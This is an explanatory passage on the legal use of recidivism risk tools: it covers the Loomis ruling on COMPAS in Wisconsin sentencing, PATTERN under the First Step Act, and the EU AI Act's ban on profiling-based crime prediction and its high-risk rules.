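Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The report also said that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison.

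The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk tools. He also treated the dismissed charges about the shooting as a serious aggravating factor, as Wisconsin law allowed. The two sentences totalled six years in prison and five under supervision.

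On appeal, Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated due process in three ways: its method was secret, it based his sentence on group data, and it counted his sex. His expert witness compared COMPAS with the way insurers sort drivers into risk groups. The company that sells the tool also states in its guide that risk assessment is "not about prediction at the individual level". According to Wisconsin's corrections department, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even with no violent offence on record.

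In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted these descriptions but still ruled against Loomis. The justices said a sentence determined by a COMPAS score would raise due process problems. But they thought a judge who considers the score together with other evidence has more information and can therefore give a more individual sentence. They also expected judges to set aside scores that do not fit the other facts. The corrections department predicts that its staff will disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and the company's guide encourages staff to use their judgment and override a score where appropriate.

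Loomis cited *Craig*, but the justices noted that he had not brought an equal protection claim. They considered only due process, and held that it did not bar the use of sex because counting sex makes the scores more accurate, which benefits both defendants and the courts. They also found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex. Their opinion cites Starr's article to show that tools which count sex give men higher scores than otherwise identical women. *Loomis* left open whether *Craig* applies to risk scores, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

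The ruling allows judges to consider COMPAS but not to use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every sentencing report that includes a COMPAS score must list these limits and carry five warnings:

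- The company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside knows how COMPAS weighs the facts.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual".
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
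- Its developers designed COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

### Whether the warning answers the objection

The warning about groups could help judges avoid the mistake that Hannah-Moffat found among Canadian practitioners, who turned a group's rate into a label for one person. But its phrase "high-risk individual" is ambiguous. If the phrase means someone who will certainly reoffend, the warning is correct, but it applies to every forecast, including the judge's own impression of Loomis, which came with no such warning. If it means someone who is likely to reoffend given the recorded facts, the warning is wrong on Dawid's account of probability, because someone who knows only a person's score should use the group's rate as that person's probability.

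The warnings also do not tell judges what share of people with a given score went on to reoffend, which would be the most useful figure. COMPAS gives scores from one to ten, and a judge needs that share to know what an eight means. Wisconsin data would be best, but no Wisconsin study existed, and the warnings do not include a rate from anywhere else. A judge who reads them learns that the score is less reliable than it looks, but not whether to discount it slightly or ignore it.

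The limits on how judges use the score go further than the warnings and address a different objection. The justices wrote that a risk tool is a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence because sentences also serve retribution and deterrence. That reason would apply even if COMPAS were never wrong.

Judges may find the limits hard to follow in practice. The ruling lets them use scores to keep low-risk offenders out of prison and to help decide whether someone can safely stay in the community. A defendant whom the judge considers too dangerous for probation will usually go to prison. In a ProPublica report that appeared in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, Slobogin said that, other things being equal, a high score will make a defendant much less likely to avoid prison or get the minimum sentence.

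*Loomis* was a poor test of the limits. The trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given them "little or no weight". Judges may sincerely believe that a score did not affect a sentence and still be mistaken, because a score can act as an anchor. The requirement to give independent reasons also makes it difficult for a defendant to prove that a score changed the sentence, since in most serious cases there are other reasons for a severe sentence.

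### Federal prisons after the First Step Act

The First Step Act of 2018, which led to PATTERN, made a risk tool part of the law for federal prisoners. These prisoners have already been sentenced, so the rules about individualised sentences do not apply in the same way. The court in *Loomis* observed that many decisions by prison and probation staff may lack the due process protections of sentencing.

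A PATTERN category can therefore have more influence than Wisconsin allows a COMPAS score to have. Pratt's credits towards earlier release do not count while he is in the medium category, unless the warden grants his petition. The petition lets him argue that he is an exception, but he has to file it and persuade the warden. Starr's equal protection argument still applies, since she extends it to parole.

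### The European ban on crime prediction from profiles

Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act prohibits AI systems that assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a web page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Act defines profiling as EU data protection law does, as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

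One of the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose, links the ban to the presumption of innocence and states that people should always be judged on their actual behaviour. The law firm Freshfields describes this as the ban's aim. The principle resembles Holder's view that a sentence should rest on what a defendant has done, but the Act applies it mainly to people whom nobody has good reason to suspect.

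On 4 February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on what the ban covers. The law firm Wiggin reports one of their examples, a police force that predicts criminal behaviour solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The Commission says such a system "may be assumed to be prohibited". But the ban does not cover all crime forecasting, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. It covers only assessments of individuals that are based solely on profiling or personality. The Act also exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

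The ban therefore depends on the kind of evidence a forecast uses, not on its accuracy. It would prohibit a system that predicted crime perfectly from people's addresses and cars, but not automatically a much less accurate one that also counted past convictions. Pratt's score includes his criminal history and a disciplinary report, and Cole's includes her own record, so neither could easily claim that a forecast rested on profiling alone. A critic could reply that a criminal record is personal data too, and that a formula turning it into a forecast is still profiling.

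The word "solely" makes the crime prediction ban narrower than the Act's ban on social scoring, which prohibits certain uses of scores for people's behaviour or character. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the social scoring ban can apply even when an official adds their own assessment, as long as the score plays a sufficiently important role in the decision. A similar test for crime prediction would cover many more tools, because officials who use risk scores nearly always consider something else too.

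### Europe's rules for other risk tools

Tools outside the ban can still count as high-risk under the AI Act. Singh and Castillo note that the Act puts recidivism risk assessment in this group. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate and give consistent results, and their developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. None of these rules sets a minimum degree of certainty about one person. The consistency requirement is relevant to predictive multiplicity, because a prisoner could ask why an equally accurate model would have labelled him differently.

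These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recidivism prediction. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities to check compliance. The regulation also gives organisations that develop or use high-risk systems a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. A prison service could use such data to check whether a score means the same thing for different ethnic groups, as PATTERN's reviewers do in the United States.

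The Act's high-risk rules will apply to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009, so they may have until August 2030 to bring it into line with the Act, unless they significantly change its design before then.
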